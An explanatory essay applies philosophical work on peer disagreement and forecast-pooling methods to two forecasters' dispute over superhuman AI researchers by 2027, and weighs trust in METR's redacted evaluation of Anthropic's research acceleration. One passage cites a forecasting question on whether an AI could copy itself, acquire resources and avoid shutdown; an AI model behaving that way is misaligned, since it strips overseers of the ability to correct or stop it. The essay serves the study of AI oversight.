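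In an example from David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

Adam Elga defends a similar view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He asks how likely you thought you were to be right if the two of you disagreed, before you heard the other person's answer. For a peer the answer is 50%, and finding that you disagree is no reason to raise it. Otherwise you could conclude that you were the better judge just by disagreeing with someone many times, without ever checking who was right. On this "equal weight" view, Ana and Ben should each move about halfway.

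Christensen allows exceptions. If one friend's answer is $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other doesn't have to take it seriously, because the calculation has obviously gone wrong. A forecaster who gives a higher chance to AI that beats top experts at everything than to a SAR has made a similar mistake, and should correct it before anyone averages the forecast with others.

Elga makes a different exception for complicated disputes. People who disagree about abortion, for example, usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither has much reason to regard the other as equally reliable. Ana and Ben may similarly disagree about whether benchmarks reflect real work, how much AI speeds up research, and how long spending can keep growing. Each could then decide that the other isn't a peer. This is a little too convenient, because it lets people ignore disagreement when it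 is most widespread. They would have better grounds for dismissing each other if they compared their forecasts on questions that have already resolved.

Kelly thinks giving both views equal weight ignores the original evidence. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines a case where the evidence supports a 30% chance, but two people misread it and believe 70% and 90%. If they average their estimates, they get 80%, which only their mistakes support. He thinks each should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that a peer read it differently. Whoever reasoned better at the start may then need to revise their estimate less.

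Ana and Ben will each think they reasoned better, but they can make some progress by checking particular steps. If Ben relied on the Wharton S-curve because it had a much lower error than METR's exponential, he should move further once he learns that the researchers fitted the two curves differently. If Ana inferred an accelerating trend from two consecutive models, she should move further once she sees how noisy the measurements are.

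When neither forecaster can find a mistake in the other's reasoning, Kelly's advice becomes close to Elga's, because each has the other's opinion as evidence and no good way to tell who judged better. Kelly's most practical lesson is to look for mistakes before averaging.

### What Aumann's theorem assumes

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people can't disagree about a probability if they started with the same prior probabilities, updated them perfectly, and have common knowledge of their current probabilities. Common knowledge means that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

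The proof is short. Ana's information divides all the possible states of the world into groups of states that she can't tell apart, and Ben's information divides them into different groups. Let M be the smallest set that contains the true state and consists of whole groups for both of them. If it is common knowledge that Ana's probability is 60%, then it is 60% in every one of her groups in M. Averaging over those groups gives

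P(SAR | M) = 60%.

The same reasoning with Ben's groups gives P(SAR | M) = 10%. A shared prior can't give two values for the same probability, so Ana's and Ben's estimates can't differ.

Aumann's result doesn't explain how people reach common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, if the number of possibilities is finite, two such people will eventually agree just by repeatedly telling each other their latest probabilities. For example, suppose a SAR will arrive only if two secret projects both succeed, and each has an even chance. Ana knows one project succeeded, so she says 50%. Ben knows the other failed, so he says 0%. Ana infers from his answer that the other project failed, and she moves to 0% as well.

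Several of the assumptions fail for AI forecasters:

- **The same prior.** Ana started at 20% and Ben at 1.8%. No amount of exchanging numbers has to remove this difference.
- **Perfect updating.** Forecasters make mistakes, and some react too slowly to new evidence, as Lifland's early revisions suggest he did.
- **Common knowledge.** Forecasters attach different definitions and conditions to their numbers, so people often don't know exactly what someone else's probability refers to.
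- **Sincerity.** Each person has to believe that the other is reporting their real probability. A company leader may want to impress investors or avoid alarming a regulator.

Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that someone is irrational or dishonest. But if two people still disagree after learning each other's views, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false, and the right response depends on which one is.

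### A procedure for two forecasters

Ana and Ben could work through their disagreement in four steps:

1. Check that they are forecasting the same event. If Ben's 10% allowed for a 30% chance of a slowdown that would rule out a SAR by the end of 2027, his answer to Ana's question would be 0.10/0.7, or about 14%.
2. Exchange evidence and put a rough Bayes factor on each item. They will then see whether they read the evidence differently or started from different defaults.
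3. Look for a question that will resolve soon and whose answer would change their minds.
4. Combine the probabilities that remain.

For the third step, suppose they ask whether an outside evaluator will find in mid-2027 that Anthropic's progress is still at least 1.7 times as fast as its old rate. They might give these invented answers:

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
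| Chance of a SAR if it is yes | 75% | 24% | 51 points |
| Chance of a SAR if it is no | 25% | 4% | 21 points |

These figures are consistent with their forecasts of 60% and 10%. For example, Ana's give 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%. A "no" would shrink the gap between them from 50 points to 21, mostly by lowering Ana's forecast. A "yes" would more than double Ben's probability but leave the gap about as wide as before. The question is useful because both expect the answer to narrow the gap on average, to 42 points by Ana's figures and 30 by Ben's.

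Finding questions that would help resolve a disagreement takes effort. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed experts about which future events would most change their views on AI risk, and arranged the answers as a tree of linked questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The questions resolving by 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The exact ratio is uncertain because only eight people judged the questions, but the result suggests that popular forecasting questions are rarely the ones that would resolve forecasters' disagreements.

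### Twenty-two people who tried to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a similar procedure on a real disagreement. It brought together 22 people with very different views of the risk from AI, half of them concerned and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all AI experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent many hours reading, discussing each other's arguments and looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. A project like this, in which opponents work together to test their disagreement, is called an adversarial collaboration.

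The concerned and sceptical forecasters in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) hardly converged. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and 208 times at the end, so the gap narrowed by about 8% on a logarithmic scale.

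Answering the questions wasn't expected to close much more of the gap. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' conditional forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap by about 5% on average, or one percentage point out of 20.

The two sides were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years by causing extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. This question covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100, so we can't attribute the whole difference between the two sets of answers to timing. But the answers do suggest that many sceptics doubted whether the danger would come this century rather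 than whether it would ever come.

According to a summary of Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), much of the disagreement came from differing views about the long-term future and which side has the burden of proof. Similarly, Ana and Ben's different defaults led them to disagree even when they agreed about the evidence. The participants clearly didn't give each other's views equal weight. They may have been too stubborn, or they may have had reasons not to treat each other as peers on this question, since one group knew more about AI and most of the other group had better forecasting records.

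The study is only indirect evidence about the dispute over the pace of AI progress. It had few participants, the organisers chose them because they disagreed, and the main question was about catastrophe by 2100. A disagreement about whether a SAR will arrive in 2027 should be easier to resolve, because the relevant evidence will be available within months.

### Combining 60% and 10%

Someone who can't tell whether Ana or Ben is the better judge may want a single number. The simplest method is the plain average:

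(60% + 10%) / 2 = 35%.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Ana's odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and Ben's are 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111, so

pooled odds = √(1.5 × 0.111) ≈ 0.408,

which is a probability of 0.408/1.408, or about 29%. The result is lower because Ben's 10% is further from even odds than Ana's 60%, and this method gives more influence to extreme probabilities.

The plain average makes sense if we think one of the two forecasters has the right model but have no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that the true figure is 60% and a 50% chance that it is 10%, which gives 35% overall. The average is also safer when a forecast may be carelessly extreme, because a single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean 0% whatever the other forecasts are.

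The geometric mean makes more sense if both forecasts contain some good judgement and we expect to keep updating the result. Suppose new evidence arrives that Ana and Ben both consider three times as likely if a SAR is coming. They could update first and then pool their forecasts, or pool first and then update the pooled figure:

| Method | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 53% | 62% |
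| Geometric mean of odds | 55% | 55% |

The order shouldn't affect the answer, but with the plain average it changes the result by nine points, even when the forecasts and evidence are the same. The geometric mean gives the same answer in either order.

The choice of method changes the answer by only six points for Ana and Ben, but it matters far more when one forecast is extreme. Averaging the adversarial collaboration's final medians of 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. In that case, it is better to report both figures and the original forecasts than to present either figure as the consensus.

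Both methods can also use unequal weights. If Ana's record justified giving her twice Ben's weight, the plain average would be 43% and the geometric mean 39%. But so few independent AI questions have resolved that weights much more unequal than two to one are hard to justify.

### When several forecasters rely on one report

Neither kind of average is right when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people each begin at 20%, or odds of 0.25, and each later says 60%. Each has multiplied their odds by 6. If they found three independent pieces of evidence, someone who knows all three should multiply the odds by 6 three times:

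0.25 × 6³ = 54, which is 98%.

If all three read the same report, the factor of 6 counts only once, and the probability stays at 60%. In an intermediate case, the report might account for a factor of 4, and each person might also have independent evidence worth a factor of 1.5. The odds are then 0.25 × 4 × 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, or 77%.

Many forecasts from November 2026 rely heavily on a single report, by METR. Lifland and colleagues say that it was the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. Zvi describes their change of mind in a post that also covers new predictions from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and he says there that many people were reconsidering their timelines in response to METR. If we start with METR's finding and then add each of these forecasts as new evidence, we count the finding several times.

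If several careful forecasters read METR's report and none finds a serious flaw, the report is less likely to have an obvious one. But they could all have missed the same flaw, especially since Anthropic had removed much of the evidence that might have revealed it. It is best to ask each forecaster what they would have predicted without the report, combine those answers, and then adjust the combined forecast once for the report.

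Forecasters who expect slow progress can make the same mistake. If three sceptics all cite Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work, they add little to what Naam found.

### What outsiders can infer from redacted findings

Theories of peer disagreement assume that both people have the same evidence, but METR's investigators and outsiders don't. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and outsiders can read only the redacted version. An outsider can therefore weigh both the published data and the fact that people who saw more came to believe that progress had roughly doubled.

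The published data alone leave the size of the acceleration uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate from the benchmark index is an acceleration of 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. An outsider with only these results could reasonably have settled on an estimate below 2.

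METR's testimony should raise that estimate. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, so it could have given a lower figure if the hidden evidence had pointed clearly to a smaller acceleration. But an outsider can't infer that the hidden evidence is overwhelming, because METR remained very uncertain after seeing it.

The redactions are weak evidence of a large acceleration. Anthropic says the details could help its competitors, which would make sense if it had found especially good methods. But a company would also want to hide ordinary methods, so the redactions would have been nearly as likely without a large acceleration.

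### How much trust limits the evidence

The weight of testimony depends on how likely the investigators would have been to give it if it were false. As an illustration, suppose METR would report a doubling 90% of the time if progress had really doubled, and 15% of the time if it hadn't. The Bayes factor is then 0.9/0.15, or 6. Now let b be the chance that pressure, shared assumptions or selective access would have led to the same conclusion whatever the truth was. The Bayes factor becomes

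(b + 0.9(1 − b)) / (b + 0.15(1 − b)).

| Chance that the conclusion didn't depend on the truth | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6 |
| 10% | 3.9 |
| 20% | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1.7 |

A small doubt about the investigators greatly weakens their evidence. If the doubt is b, the Bayes factor can't exceed 1/b even if their methods are otherwise perfect, so a 10% doubt limits it to 10. Improving evidence that stays hidden can't raise that limit, but publishing the evidence can, because readers can then rely less on the investigators.

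Ajeya Cotra, giving her own views rather than METR's, makes a related distinction in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written before METR's report came out. She says outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust that they made the right judgement calls on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets other scientists find out which evaluators are competent. The redacted report falls well short of Cotra's standard because its main conclusion depends on judgement that outsiders can't check.

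### Incentives and social ties

METR is partly independent of AI companies. It runs on donations and doesn't accept payment from them, though they give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It has also publicly criticised Anthropic, saying in May 2026 that one of the company's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion.

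But METR needs the company's cooperation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about the split. That check wouldn't have changed the estimate of acceleration, but the cancellation shows that the company could decide what the investigators examined. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part of this standard more clearly than the operational part, because it can't do this kind of work without access.

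Personal connections matter too. One of the report's co-authors declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the co-author's work, and METR has since changed its policy to require staff in this position to withdraw. No METR employees held equity in Anthropic at the time, but Mother Jones reports that METR has said some have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Friends can influence each other's judgement without anyone being dishonest, for example by making certain assumptions seem normal.

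These pressures are a reason to give METR's conclusion less weight only if they would have pushed it towards a doubling, which isn't clear. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and faster research might have appealed to investors. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, and a finding of rapid acceleration could bring stricter obligations under the company's safety policy. Zvi says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the result.

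Anthropic's public statement in August, that its research speed hadn't yet doubled, shows how people can get a misleading impression from what a company chooses to publish, even if they can trust it not to lie. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. The public statement matched the central estimate, but an outsider could easily have taken it to mean something like 1.3x.

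Selection can also distort what the public hears. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers and that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Under Anthropic's new system, evaluators with the lowest level of access need its approval to publish. If a company approves favourable findings more often than unfavourable ones, the published findings will look better than the full set, even if every evaluator is honest. METR has a higher level of access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it can't veto METR's findings. METR's future reports should therefore carry more weight than those of an evaluator who needs permission to publish.

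A second team with the same access could test METR's judgement. If it independently reached a similar estimate, outsiders would have less reason to worry about METR's assumptions and social ties. But both teams would depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between teams using separate data. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's stronger proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then compare the full report with the public one, though ordinary forecasters might still have to rely on the lawmakers' account of it.
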